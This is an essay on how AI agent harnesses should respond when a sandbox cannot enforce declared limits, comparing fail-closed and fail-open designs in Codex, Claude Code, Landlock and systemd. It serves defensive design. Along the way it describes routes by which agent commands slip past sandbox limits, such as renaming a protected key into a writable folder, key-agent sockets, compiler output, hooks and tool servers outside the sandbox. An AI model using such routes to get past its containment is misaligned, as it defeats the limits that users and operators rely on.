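# What an AI agent harness should do when its sandbox cannot enforce a declared restriction

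## Declared, enforced and attested restrictions

An AI agent harness is the program around a language model that turns the model's text into actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes its central loop, in which the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, runs the tools the reply calls for, returns the results, and repeats until the work is done. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness and examines the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest is roughly 100 lines of Python with one tool, a command shell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools.

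Many harnesses declare limits on what the agent may do, such as "no network access" or "write only in this folder". A sandbox enforces these limits. It is an execution environment in which the operating system, a container or a virtual machine restricts what a process can reach. The harness relies on a backend, which is the mechanism or provider that carries out the sandbox policy on that machine. Sometimes the backend cannot enforce a limit because a package is missing, the kernel refuses a request, or the backend has no way to express the limit. The limit is then declared but not enforced, and the harness needs a rule for what to do next.

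### Why an agent needs a sandbox

Without a sandbox, a tool call normally runs under the account of the person who started the harness, so a shell command from the model can open any file that person can open. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, describes running a coding agent on a fluid-flow solver and names three causes of unwanted tool calls that don't require an attacker: a misreading of the task, a misfired model output, and text in a file that the agent reads and acts on. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for macOS, also lists deliberate attacks and malware that arrives when a model invents a package name. It reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents run no sandbox.

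One alternative is to ask a person before every action. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a help page for the coding agent Codex, describes approvals and sandboxing as separate controls that work together. The sandbox sets the technical boundary, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. Inside the boundary, the agent can run routine commands without a prompt, so people don't get tired of confirming each one.

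Harnesses also check tool calls against permission rules, which list allowed and forbidden commands and paths. These checks work on the text of a command before it runs. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a `git commit` inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. The check receives only the script's name, so it misses the commit. An operating-system limit applies to the running process and to every process it starts, so wrapping a command in a script doesn't get around it.

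### How a written policy becomes an operating-system limit

On Linux, namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system, such as process numbers, mount points, user IDs or network interfaces. A process in a new network namespace has no route to the outside. Bubblewrap is a small launcher that starts a command inside new namespaces without administrator rights. Landlock is a kernel feature that lets a process restrict itself and its descendants to listed paths, with specified rights on each. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel.

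macOS has Seatbelt, a framework that applies a profile of permitted operations to a process. A container combines namespaces with resource limits and a file tree of its own, but it shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs a separate kernel on virtual hardware, which makes for a stronger wall and a heavier set-up.

Harnesses differ widely in how much operating-system sandboxing they use. Barbaste and colleagues report that, in July 2026, Codex used bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS and restricted process tokens on Windows, while five of the eleven harnesses (Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw) had no built-in sandbox. Linux, at least, has the necessary mechanisms. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on a sandbox that uses Landlock and seccomp, identifies the design problem as deciding which policies to enforce where.

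*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) contains a compact example of the translation. Let P be the process that runs the agent's command, together with all its descendants. Let W be the workspace folder, Q a set of read-only folders and T a time limit. The policy has four lines:

- writes(P) ⊆ W: every write lands in the workspace.
- reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ Q: every read stays in the workspace or the read-only folders.
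- net(P) = ∅: the process reaches no network.
- time(P) ≤ T: the process ends within the limit.

Landlock enforces the first two lines. Its ruleset pairs each path with the rights on that path. The folders in Q get the rights to read files, list directories and execute, and W gets those plus the rights to write, create and remove. For the other two lines, this design uses a separate network namespace to cut off the network and a watchdog in the parent process to kill the whole session when time runs out. The policy therefore needs three mechanisms, and a given machine may lack one of them while the other two work.

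Unlike that policy, most written policies are imprecise. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files of 64 popular code repositories and found 1,127 policies that concerned something observable on the system. Only 26.4% of them spelled out the commands, paths and patterns involved. The rest depended on the project or the task. For example, someone has to work out which command "run the test suite" refers to.

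The restriction "Do not read login keys" has the same problem. Somebody has to turn it into a list of paths, such as the SSH directory and the file with cloud credentials. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that the product has no built-in list of these paths, and that sandboxed commands can by default read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. Even a careful list can be bypassed. Joshi notes that a sandbox profile matches paths and operations and does not track the identity of each file. If the profile blocks reading a key but not renaming it, a command can move the key into a writable cache folder and read it there. A command can also use a key without opening its file, through the socket of a key agent, a helper program that holds keys in memory.

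### Four conditions of a restriction

A harness might declare a policy that forbids outbound network access, writing outside the project folder and reading login keys. The network limit applies to the agent's tools and not to the harness itself, which usually has to reach the model provider. Four different things can be true of each limit.

A declared restriction is only written down in a policy, a settings file, a product description or the model's prompt. Declaring it does not enforce it. Barbaste and colleagues found an example in OpenCode. According to the description of its file-editing tool, an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but the tool's source code doesn't track reads. Similarly, the instruction file in Roy's project can express in full that the compiler may read certain files and the agent may not, but it doesn't block access to them.

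A backend supports a limit if it has a mechanism that can carry it out. Microsoft's eXecution Container (MXC) offers one policy format for many backends on Windows, Linux and macOS. In the early preview that was public in June 2026, denied paths and host filtering did not yet work on Windows, and proxy support was missing on macOS. The same policy could therefore impose different limits on different machines. Support can also fail for a particular combination of rules. Assay, a command-line tool that runs programs under a sandbox policy, documents one such case. If a Landlock rule allows the home folder, the kernel permits everything beneath it, including the login keys in `~/.ssh`. Landlock has no deny rules, so it cannot enforce a policy that allows the home folder but denies `~/.ssh`. Narrower allow rules avoid the conflict.

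Support for a restriction doesn't guarantee that it is currently in force for a given process on a given machine. Anthropic warns that on Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs, so a correctly installed backend still fails. Bubblewrap can also fail inside an unprivileged container because it isn't allowed to mount a fresh `/proc`. The rules in the kernel may also differ from those in the policy file. NVIDIA documents a `best_effort` setting for Landlock in its agent sandbox, under which the sandbox skips any path it cannot apply and logs a warning with the reason.

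Finally, there can be evidence that the limit is in force. The simplest evidence is a probe, which attempts a forbidden action from inside the sandbox to see whether anything blocks it. Anthropic gives users a few probe commands, one of which tries to create a file in the home directory. The user has to ask the agent to run them, because a command that the user types at the harness's own shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox and so wouldn't test the limits on the agent's commands. Someone who is not at the machine can use remote attestation, which is signed evidence about the machine's hardware and software state that they can check from a distance.

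A restriction can meet some of these conditions but not others. It can be enforced without any evidence that it is, or enforced without being declared, as when an administrator has cut off a machine's network access but nobody has written that into the harness's policy.

### The enforcement gap

Let R be the set of declared restrictions and E the set that the environment enforces. The enforcement gap, R − E, is the set of declared restrictions that the environment does not enforce. Limits that nobody declared may be useful, but they don't shrink the gap.

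An advisory restriction, which holds only while the restricted program cooperates, does not belong to E. The usual example is a proxy setting. The harness sets an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, and programs that follow it send their traffic to a proxy that can refuse the connection, but a program can ignore the variable.

The harness may not know E. A restriction can be known to be absent, as when the launcher exits with an error and no sandbox exists. Or its state can be unknown, as when a backend accepts a rule and returns no word on whether the rule took effect. Write A for the declared restrictions known to be absent and U for those whose state is unknown, and suppose the rest are known to be in force. Then

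A ⊆ R − E ⊆ A ∪ U.

The gap includes everything in A and may include some or all of U. A harness may understate the gap if it counts U as enforced, or overstate it if it counts U as absent. Further evidence, such as a probe result, moves restrictions out of U and narrows the range of possible gaps.

Now put the example policy on three machines.

The full machine runs Linux with a working bubblewrap. The harness's settings list the key directories, and the kernel applies all three limits to the agent's commands.

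The bare machine has the same settings and bubblewrap package, but its operating system blocks the creation of the namespaces, so the sandbox cannot start. The launcher returns an error to the harness, which leaves no uncertainty about the gap between the declared and enforced restrictions.

The mixed machine has a backend that confines writes to the project folder, but it has no network namespace. The harness has instead set the proxy variables, and the proxy refuses every host. According to Anthropic's documentation, tools such as `curl`, `npm` and git over HTTPS read these variables, while plain `ssh` and most database drivers ignore them. A program that ignores them can still connect from the mixed machine, but not from the full machine, where the proxy is the only route out. For the login keys, the harness passed the list of paths to the backend and received no confirmation.

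| Machine | No outbound network | Writes only in project folder | No reading of login keys | Gap, R − E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | in force | in force | in force | empty |
| Bare | absent | absent | absent | all three limits |
| Mixed | advisory only | in force | unknown | the network limit, perhaps the key limit too |

The model's prompt may read the same on all three, and so may the settings file.

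### "Sandboxed" can be true of part of an agent

An agent usually runs as more than the single process the example has assumed so far. Besides shell commands, a harness may have built-in tools that read and edit files, hooks (scripts that the harness runs at fixed points), and tool servers, which are separate programs that offer the model more tools, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A sandbox around shell commands might not cover any of these.

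According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in file and web tools follow permission rules instead, so the Read tool can still read a path that the sandbox blocks unless a permission rule blocks it too. Hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access. GitHub describes a similar limit for the firewall around its Copilot agent, which applies to processes the agent starts through its Bash tool but not to tool servers or configured setup steps. OpenAI describes a sandbox for Codex that covers both built-in file operations and spawned commands. Joshi requires every harness with a sandbox to hide login keys from the file tools as well, and reports that Crewroom, Joshi's own harness, does not meet this requirement.

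Roy has the most detailed map of such coverage. It sets out fifteen ways in which the contents of a protected file could reach the agent, and marks which of them the permission rules or the sandbox would refuse in one Claude Code installation:

| Which control refuses the read | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | printing the file with `cat` |
| Sandbox only | 7 | reading it through a symbolic link |
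| Permission rules only | 1 | the built-in file-reading tool |
| Neither | 5 | a hook or a tool server that reads it |

One of the five uncovered routes is the compiler, which must be able to read the protected files for the build to work and will also print them if the agent asks for preprocessed output. The counts should be treated with some caution because Roy tried only two of the fifteen routes, both of which the harness refused, and classified the others from the vendor's documentation, the rule set and the way shells behave, with no second rater. Each row also stands for a class of routes, so five out of fifteen does not measure how often a leak would succeed. The difference in what the two controls cover is better supported, because the vendor states it explicitly in its documentation.

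The definition of the gap can account for this if each member of R pairs one limit with one part of the agent. The example policy's three limits and the agent's four parts (shell commands, built-in tools, hooks and tool servers) make twelve pairs. On the full machine, a sandbox like Claude Code's enforces the three pairs for shell commands. The three for built-in tools depend on permission rules, and the operating system does not enforce the six for hooks and tool servers. The gap on that machine is still empty if the policy was only about shell commands, but not if the policy was that "the agent" cannot read login keys.

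The direct remedy is to put the agent and all its tools inside the sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox no longer gives complete protection once a skill can reach helper tools outside it, and cites NemoClaw, which launches the whole agent inside a sandbox, as a design that avoids most of this problem. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under network, file and privilege restrictions, also applies its policy to the environment, and every child process inherits it. Anthropic recommends a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime to users who want hooks and tool servers inside the sandbox. A sandbox that contains the whole agent generally has to allow a connection to the model provider, so "no outbound network" becomes "no network except these hosts", and the allowed hosts need separate scrutiny.

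### Three possible responses

A harness that finds it cannot enforce a declared restriction can fail closed by refusing to run, or refusing the particular action, while a required control is unavailable. It can fail open and continue without the control. Or it can downgrade with disclosure, running in a lesser mode and reporting which declared restrictions are not in force.

Reyn, a small agent project, handles this choice with one configuration setting, `on_unsupported`, which can be `error`, `ignore` or `warn`. The `error` value means failing closed, and `ignore` means failing open. The `warn` option provides only part of a downgrade with disclosure, which also requires the harness to name the missing limits and narrow what the agent may do.

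## The case for refusing to run

One argument for failing closed is that people who declare a policy then make other decisions that are sensible only if its limits hold, so an unenforced limit can make those decisions unsafe too.

Human approval is the clearest example, since Codex runs routine commands inside the sandbox without asking. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an optional reviewer agent that handles approval requests in the user's place, but it examines only actions that already need approval, so nobody reviews an action that stays inside the sandbox. Suppose the model runs a project's test suite and one of the tests tries to upload files from the home folder. The upload fails if the sandbox blocks network access. Without the sandbox it succeeds, and neither the user nor the reviewer agent has checked the command, because Codex skipped approval on the assumption that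 the sandbox would contain it.

People also rely on declared limits when they leave an agent running overnight or let it work on unfamiliar code. For example, OpenAI recommends running Codex without its own sandbox in a development container only if the repository is trusted, because a malicious project can then take anything in the container, including the Codex credentials.

The harness has no record of the decisions people made because they were relying on a restriction. It may detect that the network limit is missing, but it can't detect that somebody opened a stranger's repository because of that limit, so it can't determine what else should change. Refusing to run gives the people who made those decisions a chance to revisit them before anything happens.

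Under this view, a user can still run Codex without a sandbox by selecting `danger-full-access`, which removes the declared restrictions. R is then empty, so R − E is also empty and the harness has no reason to refuse. OpenAI recommends this setting for Docker containers that block the operations its sandbox needs, provided that the user configures the container to supply the isolation. Here a person knowingly changes the policy, whereas under a fail-open rule the software drops the limit by itself.

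### Fail-safe defaults and the NIST controls

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes fail-safe defaults among its design principles for secure systems. A later set of lecture slides, *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, gives the rule as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A system should start from no access and grant it only when stated conditions hold. Saltzer and Schroeder's reason was that mistakes are easier to notice this way. A faulty rule for granting access usually turns away someone who should get in, and that person complains, while a faulty rule for excluding people lets in someone who should be kept out, which can go unnoticed for a long time.

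The 1975 principle is about access decisions. To apply it to a broken sandbox, the harness has to treat "the sandbox is in force" as one of the conditions for running a command. If the sandbox is not in force, or the harness cannot confirm that it is, the command has no permission to run.

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) last revised in 2020, includes three controls that support refusing to run. Under SA-8(23), "secure defaults", a system that fails to complete its initialization should either perform the requested operation with secure defaults or not perform it. Under SA-8(24), "secure failure", a failed component should deny access rather than grant it. SC-7(18), "fail secure", covers devices that guard a network boundary, such as routers, firewalls and application gateways.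 If one of them fails, the system must not enter a state in which its intended security properties no longer hold. A harness's network proxy resembles these devices. A sandbox around one process on a laptop resembles them less, so SC-7(18) supports the argument there only by analogy.

Two other controls often come up here, but they are less specific. SC-24 (Open Security Architecture, *SC-24 Fail in Known State*) requires a system to fail to a known state, but leaves the organisation to specify the state, the failures covered and the information to preserve. SI-17 (Cloudaware, *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures*) requires the organisation to list failure conditions and a procedure for each. An organisation could satisfy both with a planned degraded mode. They still count against a harness whose developers never decided what it should do when the sandbox fails to start.

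SA-8(24) allows a system to reconfigure itself around a failed component and provide some of its functions instead of shutting down, as long as it still enforces the security policy. NIST's guidance therefore supports refusing whatever would breach the policy, which may be much less than the whole session. Refusing too much is risky because, according to the same catalogue, users may disable security mechanisms that frustrate them.

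Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that denying access may no longer be a sufficient safe default for connected devices, cars and planes. A coding agent on a laptop can usually stop without hurting anyone. Stopping an agent halfway through a database migration is harder to defend, so a harness that fails closed should check for restrictions it can't enforce before such work begins.

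### Codex's translation rule

Codex has several sandbox backends of different strength, so its developers had to decide when a weaker one is good enough. Their answer depends on which of two forms a file policy takes. The older form has a few fixed modes, which let the agent read the whole disk and write either nowhere or only under certain folders. The newer form, a "split" policy, sets read, write or no access for each path. On Linux, bubblewrap can enforce split policies directly, while an older backend that uses Landlock supports only policies that the older form can express.

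OpenAI's *codex-core*, the notes on Codex's central library, permits the Landlock path only when a split policy "round-trips" through the older form without changing its meaning. The test amounts to four steps:

1. Resolve relative paths against the current folder, so that both forms refer to the same places.
2. Translate the split policy into the older form.
3. Translate the result back into a split policy.
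4. Compare what the original and the result permit. If they permit the same things, Landlock will do. If they differ, the policy needs bubblewrap, and Codex refuses it where no available backend can enforce it.

OpenAI's own example of a policy that needs bubblewrap makes `/repo` writable, blocks `/repo/a`, and makes `/repo/a/b` writable again. The older form has no way to block a folder inside a writable one, so the closest translation makes everything under `/repo` writable:

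| File | Original policy | After the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| `/repo/main.py` | read and write | read and write |
| `/repo/a/notes.txt` | no access | read and write |
| `/repo/a/b/out.txt` | read and write | read and write |

In symbols, let M(p) be the set of path-and-right pairs that policy p permits, t the translation into the older form and u the translation back. The test is

M(u(t(p))) = M(p).

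A rule that only guarded against extra access could accept M(u(t(p))) ⊆ M(p), where the translated policy permits no more than the original. Requiring equality also rules out a backend that would block files the policy allows, causing commands to fail for reasons the user could not find in the settings.

The example policy from the previous section fails this test. The round trip preserves "write only in the project folder" but loses "no reading of login keys", because the older modes allow the agent to read the whole disk. A harness under this rule would refuse to use Landlock for the full policy, even though Landlock could have enforced the write limit.

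According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex refuses to run a command on macOS if Seatbelt cannot enforce the selected policy. On Windows, Codex has a stronger "elevated" backend and a weaker "unelevated" one. In March 2026 the weaker backend supported only policies that allow reading the whole disk, and Codex refused anything stricter. According to a later version of OpenAI's notes, that backend also supports read-only folders inside writable ones, so Codex refuses fewer policies. It still refuses those that need a folder with no access or a writable folder inside a read-only one. In an earlier change, OpenAI's developers said their purpose was to avoid "silently granting broader access than intended".

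Codex's developers applied the same reasoning to requests from other programs. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* records an April 2026 change that removed an old setting for read access. If a program still sends the setting's full-access value, Codex ignores it, since the older modes already allow full reading. If the program sends the restricted-access value, Codex rejects the request, because ignoring that value would let the agent read more than the request allows.

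A strict rule can also refuse too much. On Linux, Codex used to compare the raw form of old and new policies, so it rejected some that were worded differently but had the same effect. OpenAI's *linux sandbox* reports that the developers changed it to compare the policies' meaning.

The rule also allows some substitutes. Sandboxed commands in Codex failed on some older Linux distributions because their version of bubblewrap lacks an option Codex needs. Switching all users to Landlock would have stopped the failures, but the developers rejected this because it would have weakened the default sandbox. Their March 2026 fix made Codex fall back to a built-in copy of bubblewrap and show a warning at startup. That copy enforces the same policy, so Codex has no reason to refuse to run.

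All of this is OpenAI's account of its own software. It shows what the rule is and why the developers chose it, but not how reliably every version of Codex follows it.

### Refusal by a backend, a cluster or an evaluator

In Codex, the harness checks the policy against the backend, but a backend can also do this check itself. The Go library *sandbox* has a local runner that executes commands directly on the host with no isolation. The runner accepts only the default network setting, which applies no policy. If a caller requests no network, a list of permitted hosts or a proxy, the runner returns a "not available" error and doesn't start the command.

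The library is stricter still about memory and processor limits, which it enforces by measuring the processes at intervals with `ps`, a standard system tool. If `ps` cannot run, the library rejects the limits. If measurement fails during a run, it kills the processes, even without evidence that they exceeded their limits. A harness can therefore refuse to continue a command that has already started when it can no longer check whether a limit holds.

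The file limits are weaker. A request can specify the folder in which a command starts, and the runner checks that this folder lies inside the permitted root, but it doesn't confine the command to that root once it is running. The library's capability report discloses this. However, the request format has no field for "confine writes to this folder", so the runner has nothing to reject, and a caller who wants that limit has to read the report to learn that it is unavailable. The package index listed no other project that imports version 0.5.5, released in August 2026, so the library is evidence that the design is workable, but not that it is common practice.

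Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a cluster of machines, can refuse a sandbox before it exists. Its central server can check each creation request against an admission policy. Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* rejects any sandbox that doesn't specify gVisor, a kernel in user space that separates the workload from the host's kernel. It also rejects sandboxes that share the host's network, mount the host's folders or run as root. The policy covers helper containers as well. In one of its examples, the main container is harmless, but the server rejects the sandbox because its setup container is privileged.

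The developers tested this policy with one compliant sandbox and seventeen that each broke a rule. The server accepted the compliant one and refused the rest. The tests used only the Kubernetes server and its database, not a full cluster, so no container ran. They show that the server refuses a request with the wrong fields, but they don't check whether gVisor is installed and working on the chosen machine. The policy reduces the risk that it isn't by sending sandboxes only to machines labelled as having gVisor.

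An evaluator can also refuse to give a score. LatticeFlow AI's *Execution Sandbox (Claude Managed Agent)*, an automated check for agents that run with root privileges, tests whether something outside the sandbox contains those privileges. If a customer hosts the environment, the check raises an error, on the grounds that only a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break out) could verify the isolation. An error is more accurate here than a score of zero, which would imply that the isolation is known to be absent.

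For an environment in Anthropic's cloud, the check looks up the environment's type and gives it full marks based on Anthropic's guarantee, without trying to escape from it. The error is a sound refusal, but the full marks add no evidence beyond that guarantee.

### Refusing the session, the command or the capability

A harness can refuse to start the session, start it but refuse to run a particular command, or withhold a single capability, such as web access, and leave the rest of the agent working. The following table applies each level of refusal to the three machines, assuming the harness treats an unknown limit as absent.

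| Machine | Session | Command | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | starts | shell commands run | the harness withholds nothing |
| Bare | doesn't start | the conversation and the built-in file tools work, but no shell command runs | the harness has to withhold the whole shell |
| Mixed | doesn't start | no shell command runs, since any of them might use the network | the harness can withhold its own web tool, but has to withhold the shell too |

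Capability refusal seems to be the most precise answer, but the mixed machine shows that it works only for tools the harness supplies itself. The harness can withhold those tools because the model has no other way to call them. A shell command gets network access from the operating system, and the mechanism that would block that access is missing. Permission rules can't replace it because they don't catch what a script does. The harness can therefore deny a capability to a shell command only by refusing to run the command.

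On the mixed machine, refusing to run makes no use of the write limit, which the sandbox can enforce. The user loses the shell because the sandbox can't enforce two other limits, and may be tempted to delete those limits from the policy to get it back.

Refusing only shell commands, rather than the whole session, lets the user keep discussing the code with the model and lets the built-in tools keep reading and editing files. But those tools, like hooks and local tool servers, may run outside the sandbox, where they could still reach the login keys. A hook may run before the model has asked for any command. Refusing the session is the simplest way to block all of them.

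Codex mostly refuses individual commands. For instance, version 1 of Microsoft's Windows Subsystem for Linux cannot create the namespaces that bubblewrap needs. Codex now detects that system and rejects any shell command that would require bubblewrap, with an error message that gives the cause. Before April 2026, the command failed later with a raw bubblewrap error. Navigara's listing of Codex commits includes a September 2026 change for Microsoft's MXC. With this change, Codex rejects a request only if MXC is unavailable or the request includes something the MXC route doesn't support, such as an interactive terminal or managed networking.

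A refusal in Codex also doesn't have to be final, because the approval policy lets a person permit a particular command to run outside the sandbox. This is consistent with failing closed, since a person reviews the command that the sandbox would have covered. An unattended run has no one to approve the command, so it must either stop or continue without the restriction. Refusing to start the session suits those runs better, because an error at the start wastes less work than one that appears hours later. Claude Code refuses to start without its sandbox only if the user turns on a setting.

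### When the backend wrongly reports success

A harness can refuse to run a command only if it detects that the sandbox cannot enforce a restriction. If the sandbox backend accepts the policy and returns success but enforces nothing, a fail-closed harness runs the command just as a fail-open one would.

In an early version of Codex, the function that mounted protected folders as read-only skipped the mounts and returned success when Linux denied the creation of namespaces. OpenAI did this on purpose, so that set-up could continue and Codex could still apply Landlock. But the function returned the same value whether or not the mounts existed, so any code that relied on that value would have treated them as present. Landlock could not make up for the missing mounts because it has no deny rules.

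Refusing to run prevents only the enforcement gaps that the harness detects from affecting a run. Suppose a share g of attempted runs start with a gap, and the harness detects a share d of those gaps. If the harness fails open and runs anyway, a share g of attempted runs go ahead with limits missing. If it fails closed and refuses to run when it detects a gap, the share is g(1 − d). For illustration, if g is 10% and d is 60%, refusing reduces the share from 10% to 4%, but if d is zero, the share stays at 10%.

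Refusing to run may even do some harm when the harness fails to detect a gap in enforcement, and the danger grows with users' trust in the rule. People who know that a harness refuses to run without its sandbox will reasonably assume that the limits hold whenever it runs. They may then give it credentials or skip a review that they would have insisted on with a harness that made no such promise.

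As well as refusing to run when it can't enforce a restriction, a harness should check that each restriction works, for example with a probe before the first command, and treat a failed or missing check as a reason to refuse. Codex treats a failed check this way when a policy blocks files by pattern, such as every file ending in `.env`. On Linux, it searches for matching files before it launches the sandbox, then masks each one. If the search program isn't installed, Codex uses its own slower substitute. If the search fails for any other reason, Codex abandons the launch, because an incomplete list would leave some of the files readable.

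Even this check can miss files, because users can cap how many folders deep the search goes, and a matching file below the cap is left off the list. The search still succeeds, so Codex has no error to act on. Trying to read that file from inside the sandbox would reveal the gap.

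## The case for continuing without the control

Supporters of failing open treat a sandbox as one layer of protection among several. If it is missing, file permissions still apply, a person may be approving commands, and version control can undo bad edits. Refusing to run because one layer is missing gives up everything the program would have done.

Supporters of continuing also argue that a feature that works fully on new systems and partly on old ones may protect more people than an all-or-nothing feature. Developers have little reason to adopt a feature that stops their program from starting for some users. Landlock and systemd, two established parts of Linux, both allow partial protection on older systems.

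### Best-effort enforcement in Landlock

Landlock has gained its restrictions gradually. The first version, in Linux 5.13, could restrict only file access, and the fourth, in Linux 6.7, added TCP ports. Because programmers usually don't know which kernel their program will run on, Salaün (2026) calls it "safer to follow a best-effort security approach" in *Landlock*, the kernel's guide for programmers. This approach protects users as far as their kernel allows.

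Salaün's sample code checks the kernel's Landlock version, removes every restriction that version doesn't support, skips any rule this leaves empty, and applies the rest. If the kernel has no Landlock at all, the code prints a message and reports success. The program therefore runs no matter how many of its declared restrictions the kernel can't enforce.

The documentation of a Landlock library for the Rust language, docs.rs' *landlock 0.4.5*, matches each Landlock version to a kernel. For a policy of "no changes outside the project folder, no network", best effort gives these results:

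| Kernel | Landlock version | Files outside the project folder | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 5.10 | none | no limit | no limit |
| Linux 5.15 | 1 | a command can't write to them, but can still empty them | no limit |
| Linux 6.2 | 3 | a command can neither write to them nor empty them | no limit |
| Linux 6.7 | 4 | as on 6.2 | no TCP connections, but UDP still works |

Salaün makes a similar argument about kernels that lack a particular Landlock bug fix. A program that turned off its sandbox on such a kernel could leave the system less secure than if it had kept best-effort protection.

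That reasoning depends on comparing a partial sandbox with no sandbox, which is the right comparison for a program that people will run either way. A photo viewer that restricts itself with Landlock would still open photos on an old kernel, so any restriction is a gain. An agent harness can also decline to run a command. Best effort on Linux 5.15 is better than running the command with no limits, but it may be worse than not running it.

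A partial sandbox can also protect less than it seems to. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, a post introducing Claude Code's sandbox, explains that file and network isolation depend on each other. Without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out login keys, and without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. On Linux 5.15, Landlock supplies only file isolation.

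By default, Landlock's Rust library silently ignores unsupported restrictions, which its developers call "a sane choice for most use cases". One of the two alternatives they provide, `SoftRequirement`, drops the whole sandbox if the kernel lacks a particular feature. Their example is a program that has to move files between folders. The first version of Landlock always blocked such moves, so the program is better off with no sandbox than with one that breaks it.

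`HardRequirement` returns an error if a restriction is unavailable. The developers suggest it for security programs that want to guarantee a minimum set of restrictions before they launch an untrusted component. Their sample code requires everything in Landlock's first version and treats later additions as best effort. An agent harness that launches commands written by a model fits this description well, so Landlock's default is a weaker argument for failing open in a harness than it first appears.

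sandboxec's *kernel compatibility*, a guide to a small tool that runs commands under Landlock, makes best effort something the user has to request. It recommends the option for development machines and for scripts that run on many kernels, and advises against it for production security boundaries and for systems that several customers share.

### Hardening options in systemd

systemd starts and supervises background services on most Linux distributions. A service's configuration can include hardening options such as `ProtectSystem=`, which makes system folders read-only for that service. The systemd manual, which Arch Linux publishes online, recommends as many of these options as the service can tolerate, and warns that many are "gracefully turned off" where the underlying mechanism is unavailable. `ProtectSystem=`, for example, has no effect if the kernel lacks file-system namespaces or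 if a container manager withholds them. The developers added this warning in a change titled *man: document that most sandboxing options are best effort only*.

The manual doesn't explain this design, but the likely reason is that the same service configuration goes out to laptops, servers and containers. If one unsupported option stopped the service, packagers would have to leave out any option that wasn't supported everywhere.

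systemd does refuse in some cases. `AppArmorProfile=` names a security profile for a service to run under. The option has no effect if AppArmor, the kernel feature behind it, is off. If AppArmor is on but the named profile isn't loaded, the service fails to start. Salaün's sample code makes much the same distinction, since it continues on a kernel without Landlock but returns an error if a kernel with Landlock fails to apply the rules. In both designs, a missing mechanism is an ordinary property of the machine, while a failure in an available mechanism is a fault.

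This distinction is hard to apply to the bare machine, where a security policy stops bubblewrap from creating namespaces. systemd's treatment of containers suggests that its developers would consider the mechanism unavailable and continue without it. A user who installed bubblewrap and turned the sandbox on might reasonably call the failure a fault.

### Claude Code's default

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and it doesn't work on native Windows. If the user has turned it on but it can't start, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed, according to Anthropic's *settings reference*. The setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` changes this behaviour. Its default is `false`. When it is `true`, the result depends on where the failure occurs:

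- If the platform doesn't support the sandbox or a required package is missing, Claude Code exits with an error at startup.
- If the sandbox passes that check and then fails to initialise, the session continues, but Claude Code refuses each command that should run in the sandbox.
- In an environment that Anthropic hosts, the session can start anyway with a warning, and it doesn't enforce the user's file and network rules.

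In "strict sandbox mode", Claude Code ignores the model's requests to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. This applies only while the sandbox is running, so commands can still run unsandboxed if the sandbox never starts. Anthropic tells users who want to prevent that to set `failIfUnavailable` too.

Anthropic suggests `failIfUnavailable` for organisations that require sandboxing "as a security gate". The default, which is to continue without the sandbox, therefore suits people who treat it as an extra layer of protection.

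The setting also shows how refusal can leave users without an agent. If an organisation turns it on for all its users through Anthropic's server, Claude Code exits at startup on every native Windows machine. Those users can't run it until someone applies one of Anthropic's suggested remedies, which are to deliver the setting only to macOS and Linux machines, or to move the Windows users into a Linux environment or a container.

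### Expected loss against the cost of stopping

The decision can be written as a comparison. Let p be the chance that a run does something the missing control would have stopped, L the loss if that happens, and C the cost of not running. Continuing is the better choice if

p × L < C,

or, put another way, if p is below C / L.

p includes only what the control would have stopped. A leak through a tool server that the sandbox never covered doesn't count, because it is just as likely when the sandbox works. C is often much smaller than the value of the task, since refusing may only delay the task until someone repairs the sandbox. On the bare machine, the repair is a short security profile that lets bubblewrap create namespaces.

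Two hypothetical cases show how much the answer can vary. In the first, an agent works on a public repository in a throwaway container with no credentials, and nobody reviews its commands. In the second, an agent works on a laptop that holds the keys to a company's production systems, and a person approves each command.

| | Throwaway container | Laptop with production keys |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1% | 0.1% |
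| L | $50 | $500,000 |
| p × L | $0.50 | $500 |
| C | $20 | $100 |
| Better choice | continue | refuse |
| p at which the choice changes | 40% | 0.02% |

Nobody can estimate p very accurately. This hardly matters for the container, because p could be almost forty times higher without changing the answer. Continuing on the laptop is justified only if someone can be confident that p is below 1 in 5,000.

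The comparison also depends on the number of runs. If a lasting repair costs C and the user makes n runs without it, the comparison becomes n × p × L < C. The expected loss in the container reaches $20 after 40 runs, so even there the sandbox is eventually worth repairing.

A vendor has to choose one default for all its users. Suppose 990 of them have the container and 10 have the laptop, and each makes one run:

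- If everyone continues, the expected loss is $5,495, of which the ten laptops account for $5,000.
- If everyone refuses, the cost is $20,800.
- If the containers continue and the laptops refuse, the total is $1,495.

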